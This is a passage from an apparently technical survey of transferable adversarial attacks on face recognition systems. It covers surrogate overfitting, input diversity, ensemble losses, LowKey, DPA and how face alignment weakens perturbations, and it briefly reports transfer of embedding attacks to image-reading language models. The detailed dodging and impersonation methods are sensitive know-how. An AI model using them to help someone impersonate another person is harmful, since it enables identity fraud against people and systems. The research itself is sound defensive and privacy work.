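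Their results also show that averages can be misleading. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on the surrogate, but on other detectors AutoAttack averaged 7.21% and CW-EOT 19.52%. When the researchers counted an attack as successful if a version from any of several surrogates fooled the target, the rate reached 64.48%, even though no surrogate had the target's architecture or all of its manipulated training images. An attacker without feedback from the target would not know which version to use. Still, a low transfer rate from one surrogate may only mean that the surrogate was a poor match.

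### Overfitting to the surrogate

A search can overfit an image to its surrogate, just as training can overfit a network to its data. The surrogate's gradient can be split into a part it shares with the target network's gradient and an unshared part. If each network's unshared part is twice as long as the shared part, and the three parts are at right angles to each other, the cosine between the two gradients is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Every step follows both parts of the surrogate's gradient, but later steps can keep lowering the surrogate's loss through the unshared part alone. This has no effect on the target network and uses up pixel changes that could have followed the shared part.

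Zhong and Deng ran searches of 13 to 1,500 steps on face recognisers and tracked the distance between the altered image's embedding and the target person's. With the plain attack, and with momentum added, the distance on the surrogate kept shrinking, but the success rate on other networks hardly changed.

Extra steps sometimes make an image less likely to fool another network. A single large step on the WebFace network fooled the network trained on MS-Celeb-1M 6.11% of the time, while 13 smaller steps fooled it only 4.95% of the time. From VGGFace2 to WebFace, however, taking 13 steps instead of one raised success from 23.60% to 65.95%. The early steps usually help, but the surrogate's loss doesn't show when further steps stop helping. Testing the image on a network not used in the search is a better guide, just as held-out data is when training a network.

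### Random resizing and padding

The main remedies all prevent the search from relying on the details of one fixed network looking at one fixed image. Input diversity, the DI attack of earlier sections, varies the image. Each step of the search then runs as follows:

1. With probability p, resize the current image to a random size and pad it with blank pixels at random positions to restore the usual dimensions. Otherwise leave it alone.
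2. Compute the loss on this version.
3. Backpropagate through the network and then through the padding and resizing, which gives a slope for every colour value of the unresized image.
4. Take the usual step on the unresized image, and draw a new size and position for the next one.

A 112×112 crop shrunk to 100×100 can sit in 169 positions within the original frame. A pattern that works only when particular pixels line up with the surrogate's filters will help in some positions and hurt in others, so its contributions tend to cancel over many steps. A slightly darker eyebrow has much the same effect in every position, so its contributions tend to add up.

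Zhong and Deng applied random shifts, rotations and changes of scale at every step. Adding these transformations to momentum raised the impersonation rate from 22.14% to 74.05% for transfer from WebFace to VGGFace2. The rate between two very different architectures, MobileNet and Inception-ResNet, rose from 13.52% to 54.24%. Random noise had little effect. With the transformations, the distance on the surrogate fluctuated and ended higher than without them, while the distance on the other networks ended lower, as one would expect if the transformations reduced overfitting.

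### Smoothing the gradient

The translation-invariant attack looks for a perturbation that works on many shifted copies of the image at once. Computing a gradient for each copy would be slow, but there is a shortcut. A convolutional network responds to a slightly shifted picture in nearly the same way, so the gradient for a shifted copy is close to a shifted copy of the original gradient. The average over all the shifts is then approximately

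**W** ∗ ∇L(x)

where ∗ stands for convolution and **W** is a small grid of weights, one for each shift. In other words, the attack computes one gradient, blurs it, and steps along the result.

Suppose the slopes along a row of pixels alternate between 4 and −2. A sign step would push neighbouring pixels in opposite directions. Blurring the slopes with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ turns each of them into 1, because ½ × 4 − ¼ × 2 − ¼ × 2 = 1 and −½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ¼ × 4 = 1. A sign step then moves all the pixels the same way. The blur has removed the fine alternating pattern, which another network's filters might well not pick up, and kept the broad change.

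This weakens the effect on the surrogate, since the step no longer follows its gradient exactly. The shortcut may also suit faces less well than other objects. The front end aligns every face, so the network probably responds differently to a face that is several pixels out of place, which makes small shifts safer.

### Varying the surrogate itself

An attack can vary the network instead of the image. At every step, Zhong and Deng's DFANet randomly sets a share of the outputs of the surrogate's convolutional layers to zero, a technique called dropout, and keeps the same zeros when it computes the gradient, so each step uses a slightly different network. With 10% of the outputs removed from a ResNet-50, the success rate of plain impersonation from WebFace to VGGFace2 rose from 7.29% to 39.63%, and that of the version with momentum and input diversity rose from 74.05% to 84.52%. Removing too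 few outputs leaves the networks nearly identical, while removing so many that they can no longer recognise faces makes their gradients useless.

*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2024), from the same group as the earlier comparison of impersonation and dodging, presents Diverse Parameters Augmentation (DPA). DPA trains new networks, whereas dropout only produces damaged copies of one. It builds on LGV, a method that continues to train a published network and collects versions of it along the way. Those versions all descend from one set of weights, and LGV also needs the class vectors from the original training, which developers of recognisers often do not release.

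The first stage of DPA trains two networks with the surrogate's architecture for 35 epochs (passes through the training data) on the face collection BUPT-Balancedface. One starts from the published weights and the other from random weights. Both start with random class vectors, so the missing class vectors no longer matter. DPA saves each network after the first epoch, after every fifth epoch from then on, and at the end, which gives 17 networks including the original surrogate.

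The second stage computes the image. At each of 200 steps, the attack randomly transforms the image and averages the squared distance to the target person's embedding over all 17 networks. It also makes each network harder to fool. If ω is the output of a chosen convolutional layer, the attack replaces it with

ω + η sign(∇_ω L)

where L is the loss from the previous step and η is 0.0008. This moves the layer's output in the direction that raises the loss, against the attack, so the perturbation has to overcome some resistance inside the network. The pixels then take an ordinary sign step downhill, within a budget of 10 levels.

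The main test used MobileFace as the surrogate and pairs of people from Labeled Faces in the Wild, at a FAR of 0.1%. These are the impersonation rates:

| Attack | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient attack | 5.3% | 73.4% | 7.5% |
| LGV | 4.8% | 19.6% | 15.7% |
| DFANet | 7.0% | 86.4% | 11.9% |
| BPFA (resistance inside a single network) | 15.8% | 95.5% | 17.8% |
| DI | 18.4% | 97.3% | 32.9% |
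| DPA, first stage only | 35.9% | 91.3% | 67.9% |
| DPA, both stages | 67.7% | 98.2% | 90.8% |

The gain is large on the two networks that the other attacks rarely fooled, but small on IRSE50, where even the plain attack mostly worked and left little room for improvement. DFANet helped much less here than in Zhong and Deng's own tests on ResNet-50, which suggests that dropout works better with some surrogates than with others. LGV is a weak baseline, since it fooled IRSE50 far less often than the plain attack did.

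Zhou and colleagues also show that the intermediate versions matter. With only the original surrogate and the final version of each training run, three networks in all, the first stage fooled IR152 20.3% of the time and FaceNet 33.6%. The full set raised these rates to 35.9% and 67.9%. The contribution of the random starting weights is less clear, because adding the second training run improved the results but also doubled the number of newly trained networks. Both runs also used a new collection of faces, so some of the benefit may come from the data. The comparison with single-network attacks is uneven for the same reason, and Zhou and colleagues did not compare DPA with an attack on 17 recognisers that other people had trained.

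The choice of surrogate still limits the result. Starting from FaceNet, DPA fooled IR152 42.6% of the time, IRSE50 65.0% and MobileFace 56.9%. These rates were still higher than the best among the eight other attacks in that test (29.1%, 44.8% and 30.8%), but even with 17 networks, DPA failed on IR152 more often than it succeeded.

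## Optimising against several networks at once

The 17 networks in DPA all share one architecture, which may be why so many of its images failed on IR152. Another way to make an attack work on more networks is to compute the image on an ensemble of separately trained recognisers. The loss then has to combine several similarities.

### The average and the worst case

Let f₁, …, fₙ be the surrogates and x_ref the reference photograph. The similarity on network i is

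cᵢ(δ) = cos(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x_ref))

Each network has to embed both pictures, because the coordinates of separately trained networks are unrelated. For dodging, the usual ensemble loss is the average similarity:

L_avg(δ) = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ(δ)

The alternative is the worst case, the similarity on whichever network still recognises the face best:

L_max(δ) = maxᵢ cᵢ(δ)

For impersonation the directions reverse, and the search raises either the average similarity to the target person or the smallest one.

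The two losses can rank images differently. Suppose that all three surrogates have a threshold of τ = 0.18 and that two candidate images have these similarities to the subject:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Image B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Image A has the lower average similarity, but the third network recognises it easily, while image B fools all three. A's average is lower because its first two similarities are far below the threshold, where further reductions change no decision.

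A may work better than B against an unseen network. Perturbations usually have less effect there, so suppose that every similarity is 0.10 higher than on the surrogates. B's values become 0.22 to 0.25, which all count as matches. A's become −0.10, 0.10 and 0.55, so A would still fool a network that resembled either of the first two. The worst-case loss guards against failing on one of the surrogates, but an image also needs a margin below the threshold to allow for the weaker effect on unseen networks.

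### Weights between the two extremes

The worst-case loss has a practical drawback. Its gradient comes only from the network with the highest similarity, so the search may lower one network's similarity, raise another's, and jump back and forth between them. A smoother version gives each network a weight wᵢ, with all weights non-negative and adding up to 1. *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, a 2019 paper on attacks that see only a network's outputs, sets the weights by maximising a quantity that for faces would be

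Σᵢ wᵢ cᵢ(δ) − λ Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1/n)²

The first term shifts weight towards the networks that are hardest to fool, and the second pulls the weights back towards equal values. For image A, a very large λ gives each network a third of the weight, which is the plain average. With λ = 1 the weights are 0.19, 0.29 and 0.52. With λ = 0.25 they are 0, 0.05 and 0.95, which is nearly the worst case. The search recomputes the weights as the image changes.

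*Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) compared learned weights with equal ones on four classifiers of handwritten digits. The share of images that fooled all four networks at once rose from 48.17% with equal weights to 90.16% with learned weights. Equal weighting had worked well on two of the classifiers and much less well on the others. The images were tested on the same networks they were optimised to fool, so the result does not show that they transfer better to other networks.

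Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, found that an image computed from an ensemble of object classifiers with arbitrary weights often fools every surrogate but not an unseen network. Their method starts with equal weights on the surrogates, raises and lowers one weight at a time, and keeps whichever version works better, judged by the target network's scores. With 20 surrogates, it made the target network output a chosen wrong class more than 90% of the time, using about three queries per image. Good weights therefore depend on the target network, and someone who can't query it can't tell which weights to use.

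### Different thresholds and scales

The example gave every network the same threshold, but real recognisers have different ones. Suppose the thresholds are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.25. Image B, with similarities of 0.12, 0.14 and 0.15, now fails on the first network, where its similarity is lowest. The worst-case loss would go on reducing the similarity on the third network, which B already fools comfortably. Subtracting each network's own threshold corrects this:

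L(δ) = maxᵢ [cᵢ(δ) − τᵢ]

For image B the differences are 0.02, −0.04 and −0.10, so the search optimises against the first network. The differences are comparable only if every τᵢ is measured at the same false-accept rate.

Squared distances between unscaled embeddings cause a larger distortion. If one network's embeddings are ten times as long as another's, the same change in angle produces a squared distance a hundred times as large, so that network almost entirely determines the average. Scaling all embeddings to length 1 avoids this.

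Gradients can differ in size even when the losses are on the same scale. Suppose three networks have slopes of 3, −1 and −1 for one pixel. The average slope is positive, so the search lowers the pixel value, which reduces the loss on the first network and increases it on the other two. If the first network's whole gradient is three times as long as each of the others, dividing each gradient by its length makes the slopes proportional to 1, −1 and −1, and the search raises the pixel value instead.

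### When the gradients conflict

Adding networks makes it harder to find a step that helps on all of them. If n gradients have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another, their average is 1/√n as long as each one, which is half the length for four networks and 18% for thirty. If some of the gradients point in opposite directions, the average is shorter still.

In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran MI-FGSM for ten steps on ensembles of 1 to 30 object classifiers. The combined gradient shrank towards zero as the ensemble grew, until the search stalled. They suspect that the gradients of ordinary networks point in roughly random directions. But averaging thirty equally long gradients in random directions would still leave about 18% of the length of one, so some gradients probably opposed each other or had already become small.

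The attack they recommend, the common weakness method (CWA), goes through the surrogates one by one:

1. Starting from the current image, take a small step that lowers the first network's loss.
2. From there, take a small step for the second network, and so on through the ensemble.
3. Measure the total displacement from the start of the round to its end.
4. Return to the starting image and take the actual step in the direction of that displacement, with momentum.

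CWA computes each network's gradient after updates from the earlier networks have shifted the image. It favours images near which every network's loss is fairly flat and the networks' separate low points lie close together. Such an image is less likely to depend on the details of any one surrogate.

### LowKey: an ensemble of four

LowKey, which Cherepanova and colleagues released in 2021 as a web tool for protecting photographs, is the best-documented ensemble attack on face recognition. It looks for the altered photograph x′ that maximises

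(1/2n) Σᵢ [ Dᵢ(x, x′) + Dᵢ(x, G(x′)) ] − α LPIPS(x, x′)

Dᵢ(u, v) is the squared distance between network i's embeddings of pictures u and v, after a front end detects, aligns and resizes the face in each. G blurs the picture slightly. The LPIPS penalty, with α = 0.05, applies to the whole photograph, which prevents a visible box from forming around the face. The objective averages over the networks with equal weight and uses a penalty instead of a fixed budget.

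Cherepanova and colleagues built the ensemble from four networks, training two related residual designs, ResNet-152 and IR-152, once each with ArcFace and CosFace. They also trained 50-layer versions of all four, which gave them eight networks for testing.

They protected the photographs of 100 of the 530 known people in the FaceScrub collection and added a million pictures of strangers to the gallery. The probes were unaltered photographs of the protected people. The results below are rank-50 accuracies, the share of searches in which the right person appeared among the 50 closest gallery images. Lower accuracy means better protection. Without protection, every network scored about 97%.

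| Test network | In the ensemble | Images computed on this network alone | Images computed on one other network | Images from the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR-50, ArcFace | no | 0.4% | 2.8–33.8% | 3.0% |
| IR-50, CosFace | no | 0.3% | 1.6–36.5% | 2.4% |
| ResNet-50, ArcFace | no | 0.9% | 5.2–41.6% | 3.1% |
| ResNet-50, CosFace | no | 0.2% | 6.9–46.4% | 4.2% |
| IR-152, ArcFace | yes | 0.1% | 1.5–41.1% | 2.1% |
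| IR-152, CosFace | yes | 0.5% | 8.0–43.0% | 0.6% |
| ResNet-152, ArcFace | yes | 0.3% | 7.1–49.6% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-152, CosFace | yes | 0.5% | 7.6–53.0% | 0.9% |

With a poorly matched single surrogate, rank-50 accuracy stayed as high as 53.0%, while with the ensemble it was between 0.6% and 5.5% on every network tested. The ensemble's main benefit is that it works across different kinds of network. Images computed only on the IR-152 with CosFace fooled the other three IR networks slightly better than the ensemble's images did, but left accuracy at 11.9% to 18.8% on the four ResNets. Someone who doesn't know the target network can't count on picking the right surrogate, and the ensemble makes that choice less important.

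The ensemble's worst result, 5.5%, came on one of its members, although an attack on that network alone left only 0.3%. Optimising an average allows this, because good progress on three networks can make up for slower progress on the fourth.

These figures provide little evidence about unfamiliar networks. Four of the eight test networks were in the ensemble. The other four were shallower versions of the same designs, and the same team had trained them with the same routine on the same data, MS-Celeb-1M.

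Protection was also weaker on a second set of photographs, UMDFaces, where rank-50 accuracies with the ensemble were 4.5% to 15.1%. Cherepanova and colleagues think this is because the gallery is much smaller, so fewer strangers can rank above the right person. Protection also weakened when they raised α from 0.05 to 0.08 to make the alteration less noticeable, and accuracies with the ensemble were then between 12.2% and 27.0%.

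The tests on commercial services were a further step away from the ensemble, because the companies had not published their networks. The results are now historical, since they describe the services as they were around the start of 2021. Amazon's service put the right person in the top 50 in 95.4% of searches with unprotected photographs and 2.4% with LowKey. Microsoft's service, searching a gallery limited to the 530 known people, ranked the right person first 90.5% of the time without protection and 0.1% with it.

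The alterations worked less well on full-size photographs of ten people. Even with the largest alteration, Amazon's service found the right person in the top 50 in 32.5% of searches. Each person had about 17 photographs in the gallery, and a single match is enough to identify them. With five photographs per person, the rate fell to 11%.

### A theory of ensemble attacks

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, explain why fooling four networks should help against a fifth. They treat the surrogates as a random sample from a large population of networks. An image that fools the sample should then tend to fool the population, unless the sample is so small that the image overfits to it.

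Their analysis concerns classifiers, and the attack tries to raise the loss. Let L_P(x′) be the average loss of an altered image x′ over the whole population P, and let x* be the allowed image with the highest possible average. The transferability error is

TE(x′) = L_P(x*) − L_P(x′)

The transferability error is zero when x′ transfers as well as any image within the budget can. An image with zero error may still fool few networks, because even x* may fool few of them if they are very robust.

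The attacker can't compute L_P, because it averages over networks the attacker doesn't have. The attack instead maximises the average loss over the N surrogates. Yao and colleagues prove that the image it finds has a transferability error of at most twice the largest gap between the two averages on any image.

#### Vulnerability and diversity

For a squared loss, the population average splits into two parts. If y is the correct label, f(x′) a network's output and f̄(x′) the average output over the population, then

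L_P(x′) = (f̄(x′) − y)² + Var f(x′)

The first part, which Yao and colleagues call vulnerability, measures how far the average output is from the right answer. The second part, diversity, is the variance of the outputs, or how much the networks disagree about the altered image. The larger the sum of the two, the smaller the transferability error.

For example, suppose the correct label is 1, negative outputs are wrong, and the population has just three networks:

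| Outputs | Vulnerability | Diversity | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5, −1, −1.5 | 4 | 0.17 | 4.17 |
| 1, −1, −3 | 4 | 2.67 | 6.67 |

The second image has the higher loss and so the lower transferability error, yet the first network classifies it perfectly. Image A had the same problem. The theory's measure is average loss, which can be high when an image fools some networks by a wide margin but has no effect on others.

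Yao and colleagues conclude that an attack can't maximise both vulnerability and diversity at once. If outputs can only range from −1 to 1, vulnerability is highest when every network outputs −1, and diversity is then zero.

In their experiments, vulnerability mattered far more. They trained 54 small networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs from CIFAR-10, and used up to 18 of them as surrogates in one attack on a larger network, a ResNet-18. Attacks with more surrogates succeeded more often. When they followed the attack step by step, the variance was about ten times smaller than the loss. When they varied the size of the ensemble on CIFAR-10, it was about a hundred times smaller than vulnerability.

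#### The advice, and how much the proof supports it

Yao and colleagues recommend using more surrogates, making them more diverse, and choosing simpler ones if the attack overfits. The advice comes from an upper bound on the transferability error. If the surrogates are independent, then with probability at least 1 − p,

TE ≤ 4R + β √[(36/N) ln(4√2/p)]

β is the largest possible loss. R measures how flexibly images can produce different patterns of losses across the surrogates, and the known limit on it falls as 1/√N for simple kinds of network. Dependence between the surrogates makes the second term larger, which is the formal argument for diversity.

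The bound explains the direction of the effect but gives no useful guarantee for ensembles of realistic size. For p = 0.05, the second term is about 13β/√N. With four surrogates it is 6.5β, but the error can never exceed β. Even if R were zero, the bound would fall below β only with 171 or more independent surrogates.

The better evidence for the advice comes from experiments. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, also finds that combining surrogates improves transfer, and that fine-tuning the surrogates improves it further. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) increased the number of surrogate classifiers from four to six and then eight, and every attack it compared became more successful on 17 test networks. One of those attacks, CSA, uses several saved versions of each surrogate. The researchers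 kept the total at 28 versions throughout, so CSA improved because the versions were more varied, not because there were more of them.

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) proposes a way to choose a varied ensemble and applies it to object detectors. The method starts with the two candidates whose gradients have the lowest cosine similarity. It then repeatedly adds the candidate whose highest similarity to any current member of the ensemble is lowest.

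Choosing networks with dissimilar gradients makes conflicts between them more likely, and researchers disagree about whether diversity is desirable. Yao and colleagues note that some successful attacks increase the differences between surrogates, while others reduce the variation among their gradients. The two approaches may be compatible, because a varied ensemble rules out perturbations that work on only one kind of network, and a method such as CWA then helps the search find one that works on every network in the ensemble.

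### Does the target network belong to the same population?

The theory assumes that the surrogates and the target network come from the same distribution. In an appendix, Yao and colleagues discuss relaxing this by letting the distribution cover all networks with a low error rate, whatever their design. But the target still has to come from that distribution, and the surrogates have to be a fair sample of it.

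A recogniser released next year may not meet this condition. Let Q be the population of newer networks. The average loss of an image on them is

L_Q(x′) = L_P(x′) + [L_Q(x′) − L_P(x′)]

More surrogates from P help the attack raise the first term, but they don't control the difference in brackets, which depends on how the newer networks respond to the same perturbation. If training on more varied data has made the newer networks ignore the features that the image exploits, the difference could cancel most of the gain, and adding more recognisers from 2020 would not reveal this.

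Even when the assumption holds, the theory concerns an average over networks. Suppose an image fools all of the ordinary networks that make up 90% of a population and none of the stronger ones that make up the rest. Its average success rate is 90%, but it always fails against a system that uses one of the stronger networks. The worst-case objective helps only if the ensemble includes a network of that kind.

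LowKey's 50-layer test networks fit the assumption unusually well, because they were trained on the same data and with the same routine as the surrogates. Parlayıcı and colleagues, and Ahmadieh and Karimian, hold out each of four recognisers in turn. Their tests are somewhat harder because the designs differ more. But many papers use the same four networks (IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace), so an attack's designers can tune it to the whole group.

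*Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) also uses three surrogates, built on different architectures so that the images work on more than one family of designs. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly distinguishes between families of defences added to object classifiers, and warns that the usual test with a single undefended surrogate can overestimate transfer.

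### What happens with 64 surrogates

Most of these ensembles have three or four members. Liu and colleagues tested how much adding more members helps. They collected 64 publicly available object classifiers from more than twenty design families and held out seven others as targets, including Swin transformers, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt. The attack had to make a target network classify each of 100 photographs as a chosen object, such as a cat or a ship. The budget was 8/255, and the search ran for 40 steps of CWA combined with random changes to the image's frequencies.

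The success rate rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of surrogates, T:

success rate = a log T + C

Each doubling of the ensemble therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. The slope a depended on the target network's architecture, and C also varied with factors such as the attack's settings and the chosen object. Liu and colleagues report gains of more than 30 percentage points on the classifiers. If going from 1 to 64 surrogates adds 30 points, each of the six doublings adds five, and another 30 points would take 4,096 surrogates. The line must also flatten before it reaches 100%.

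The pattern depended on handling gradient conflicts. MI-FGSM also improved with more networks, but by less and not along the straight line. With few surrogates, the results varied widely with the choice of networks, so a face attack using an ensemble of three may do well or badly depending on which three networks it contains.

Liu and colleagues also show in theory that the gap between the attack's loss and the best achievable loss shrinks as 1/T. The derivation assumes that the surrogates are drawn independently from one distribution. The researchers acknowledge that theirs are not, because all are public networks trained on ImageNet, and they treat the theory only as a sign that the attack converges. The logarithmic law is fitted to measurements and has no proof.

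The same images also worked better on defended classifiers as the ensemble grew. The gains were more than 20 points on adversarially trained networks and more than 30 on DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean the image first.

In a further experiment, closer to face recognition, Liu and colleagues replaced the classifiers with 12 CLIP image encoders. They altered a picture to make its embedding match that of a target picture, which is the same objective as the impersonation loss. They then showed the results to nine language models of the time that accept images. With a budget of 16/255, the models' descriptions mentioned the target object in 42% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the object. Several of these models were commercial systems whose image encoders were not public, so an ensemble attack on embeddings can transfer to unknown networks.

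Liu and colleagues did not test any face recognisers, so the slope for faces is unknown. DPA's gain from 3 networks to 17 gives a rough indication, at about 6 percentage points per doubling on IR152 and 14 on FaceNet. But two ensemble sizes are too few to tell whether the growth is logarithmic, and saved versions of one architecture may behave differently from 17 recognisers with different designs and training data.

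## From the photograph to the network's input

A recogniser sees only the crop that the front end makes from a photograph, and websites, printers and cameras may have changed the picture before that. If P stands for everything that happens to the picture on its way to the network, a dodging image has to lower

cos(f(P(x + δ)), f(P(x_ref)))

for whichever P the system uses. Someone with full access to the recogniser can still fail because they computed δ for a different P.

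For a given crop, resizing is linear, because each new pixel is a weighted average of a few old ones. Therefore P(x + δ) = P(x) + P(δ), and only P(δ) of the perturbation reaches the network. Suppose a row of pixels carries the perturbation +8, −8, +8, −8, …, and a resize halves the row by keeping every second pixel. The network receives +8 everywhere. If the crop starts one pixel later, it receives −8 everywhere, which reverses the intended change. If the resize averages neighbouring pixels instead, the network receives no change. A uniform change of +8 would reach the network unchanged in all three cases.

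### A different face detector

Croft and colleagues measured the effect of the front end separately from that of the recogniser. They used one ArcFace network both to compute the images and to test them, and ran LowKey, MI-FGSM and TIP-IM with seven face detectors and four interpolation methods (rules for computing new pixels from old ones). They left alignment out, so the detectors differed only in where they drew the box around the face. These are some of LowKey's dodging success rates at a FAR of 5%, with the system's detector in the columns:

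| Detector in the attack | MTCNN | RetinaFace | YOLOv8 | CenterFace | Dlib | MediaPipe | OpenCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 99% | 98% | 94% | 96% | 95% | 66% |
| CenterFace | 58% | 53% | 51% | 100% | 80% | 84% | 22% |
| Dlib | 53% | 48% | 47% | 83% | 100% | 96% | 23% |
| OpenCV | 94% | 92% | 90% | 92% | 97% | 95% | 100% |

When the attack and the recognition system used the same face detector, all three attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time. The worst mismatch lowered LowKey's success rate by 78 percentage points, even though the recogniser was the network LowKey had attacked. MTCNN, RetinaFace and YOLOv8 draw similar boxes, and images computed with MTCNN worked well with the other two. But box overlap only partly explains how much the attacks weakened. In the runs where the attack used CenterFace, overlap accounted for about 15% of the variation.

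The interpolation method hardly mattered, except when MI-FGSM was computed with nearest-neighbour interpolation. LowKey's average similarity to the original photograph stayed between −0.45 and −0.59 for all 16 combinations, whereas that version of MI-FGSM left the similarity at 0.87 or higher. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies one pixel and ignores its neighbours, so the attack can change only the copied pixels, and the other interpolation methods then average those changes away. This doesn't explain why the attack also did badly against nearest-neighbour interpolation itself.

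A perturbation can weaken its own effect by shifting the box that the face detector draws. In the tests above, Croft and colleagues kept the box from the original photograph. When they ran MTCNN again on the altered photographs, the new boxes overlapped the old ones by about 93%. This small shift raised LowKey's average similarity from −0.58 to −0.30 and MI-FGSM's from −0.16 to 0.00.

Their remedy is to average the loss over nine front ends at every step, five with different detectors and four with random resizing:

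L(δ) = (1/9) Σᵢ L(Aᵢ(x + δ))

Here Aᵢ is the i-th front end. For images computed with MTCNN and tested with OpenCV's detector, this raised LowKey's success rate from 66% to 90% and MI-FGSM's from 69% to 89%. Croft and colleagues report an improvement of up to 27%, though the largest rise among the success rates they list is 24 points. The effect on MTCNN became weaker. LowKey's similarity there rose from −0.58 to −0.17, which was still low enough to dodge every time. The detectors used in the loss came from the same software library as those used in the test, so the result is weak evidence of how well the attack works on detectors it has never used.

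### Why resampling does the damage

Alignment changes the image in more ways than cropping to a detector's box does. Parlayıcı and colleagues scored the same finished adversarial images, each 256 by 256 pixels, with two front ends. The first shrank the whole photograph to the network's input size, as many published tests do. The second found the face, aligned it and cropped it, as deployed systems do. Switching from the first to the second reduced MI-FGSM's dodging success from 54.8% to 24.4%. The success of SSM-Attack, which allocates a separate budget to each pixel, fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%.

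How much success MI-FGSM loses depends partly on how the attacker prepares the surrogates' inputs. In this set, the attack lost 56% of its success when FaceNet, serving as a surrogate, received colour values on the wrong scale, and 36% when the inputs were correct.

To find the cause, the researchers added the elements of the realistic front end one at a time, on 300 photographs. These are the changes in success, in percentage points:

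| Attack | Cropping | Resampling | Rotation | Shifted landmarks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | −4.7 | −26.6 | −1.5 | +1.8 | −30.9 |
| SSM-Attack with a uniform budget | −3.6 | −17.8 | −0.3 | +4.4 | −17.3 |
| SSM-Attack | −0.4 | −9.5 | −0.4 | +3.8 | −6.6 |

The figures depend on the order of the steps, but resampling has the largest effect in every row. Cropping discards 39% of the photograph but has little effect, because changes to the background do little. SSM-Attack puts 97% of its perturbation, measured by squared size, inside the crop. Resampling matters because the aligned crop shrinks about 199 pixels to 112, whereas the whole-image resize shrinks 256 to 112. The face is therefore 1.28 times as large in the network's input, and each input pixel is computed from different pixels of the photograph.

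The perturbation moves the landmarks by about 2.6 pixels, which helps the attack by misaligning the face and making it harder to recognise. Croft and colleagues, by contrast, had computed their perturbations for one exact box, so a similar shift in the box spoiled them.

#### Noise locked to one grid

A new crop changes both where the resize samples the photograph and how large the face appears. Parlayıcı and colleagues separated these two effects. They first kept the scale and the crop and moved only the sampling positions, by a quarter or half of an output pixel. Half an output pixel is about 1.14 pixels of the photograph. MI-FGSM's success rates on 200 photographs were:

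| Unseen network | Original grid | Quarter-pixel shift | Half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 66.0% | 28.0% | 10.5% |
| IRSE50 | 47.5% | 13.5% | 3.0% |
| MobileFace | 57.5% | 22.5% | 5.5% |
| FaceNet | 47.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% |

MI-FGSM lost up to 55.5 points after a shift too small to see, while SSM-Attack lost at most 3.5 on any network. Most of MI-FGSM's perturbation is fine-grained noise, which behaves like the alternating row of +8 and −8. This noise has the intended effect only if the resize samples the same positions as it did during the search.

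The perturbation depends on exact pixel alignment because the noise is fine, not because of the MI-FGSM procedure. When the researchers computed the perturbation at 128×128 and enlarged it to fit the photograph, the half-pixel shift caused an average loss of 4.5 points instead of 30.0. The loss from the realistic front end fell from 18.6 points to 7.9, and success on the whole image rose slightly, from 59.3% to 62.9%. At 64×64 the shift caused a loss of only 1.2 points, but success on the whole image fell to 42.9% because there are fewer perturbations to choose from at that resolution.

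#### Smooth changes at the wrong scale

Smooth perturbations have a different weakness: they can become less effective when the face is larger in the aligned crop. In another test, the researchers varied the face's size, using landmarks from the unaltered photograph. On IR152, SSM-Attack succeeded 95.3% of the time at the original scale, 71.0% with the face 1.28 times as large and 52.3% at 1.47 times. At a scale of 1.28, a shaded band ten pixels wide in the network's input becomes about 13 pixels wide, and filters that responded to the narrower band may respond less to the wider one. FaceNet was much less sensitive, and the attack still succeeded 92.0% of the time at the largest scale. The new grid had already removed MI-FGSM's advantage at the original scale, and enlarging the face made little further difference.

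#### Transfer that comes from a shared grid

Noise tuned to the pixel positions that a resize samples can also make an attack seem to transfer better than it does. IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace all take 112×112 inputs. If a test shrinks the whole photograph to that size for each network, the resize samples the same positions each time, and the noise reaches all three networks intact. Part of the measured transfer then comes from the shared resize.

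FaceNet takes 160×160 inputs, so it samples different positions. With FaceNet as the unseen network, MI-FGSM lost only 9.5 points under the realistic front end. When Parlayıcı and colleagues made FaceNet use the 112×112 grid in the whole-image test, the loss rose to 28.5 points, because the attack benefited from a shared grid in that test and lost that benefit under the realistic front end.

TIP-IM computes its perturbation on the aligned crop, so it should do worse when a test shrinks the whole photograph. The researchers recorded this prediction before running the test, and the results confirmed it. TIP-IM succeeded 17.8% of the time on whole images, compared with 42.9% on aligned crops.

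### Putting the front end inside the loss

If the perturbation fails because the search used the wrong front end, the remedy is to search through the right one. Once the front end has located five facial landmarks, written ℓ, each pixel of the aligned crop is a weighted average of pixels in the photograph, so a matrix A_ℓ can represent alignment, cropping and resizing together. The dodging loss becomes

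L(δ) = cos(f(A_ℓ(x + δ)), f(A_ℓ x))

Let **g** be the gradient with respect to the crop's pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the photograph is A_ℓᵀ**g**. The transposed matrix passes each crop pixel's slope back to the photograph pixels that contributed to that crop pixel, in proportion to their weights. For a 256×256 photograph, this step turns 37,632 slopes into 196,608. LowKey worked this way in 2021, but later methods largely abandoned it.

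The attacker rarely knows the exact front end, so the loss should cover a range of them. Expectation over transformation, a method from 2018, minimises the average loss over a distribution T of transformations:

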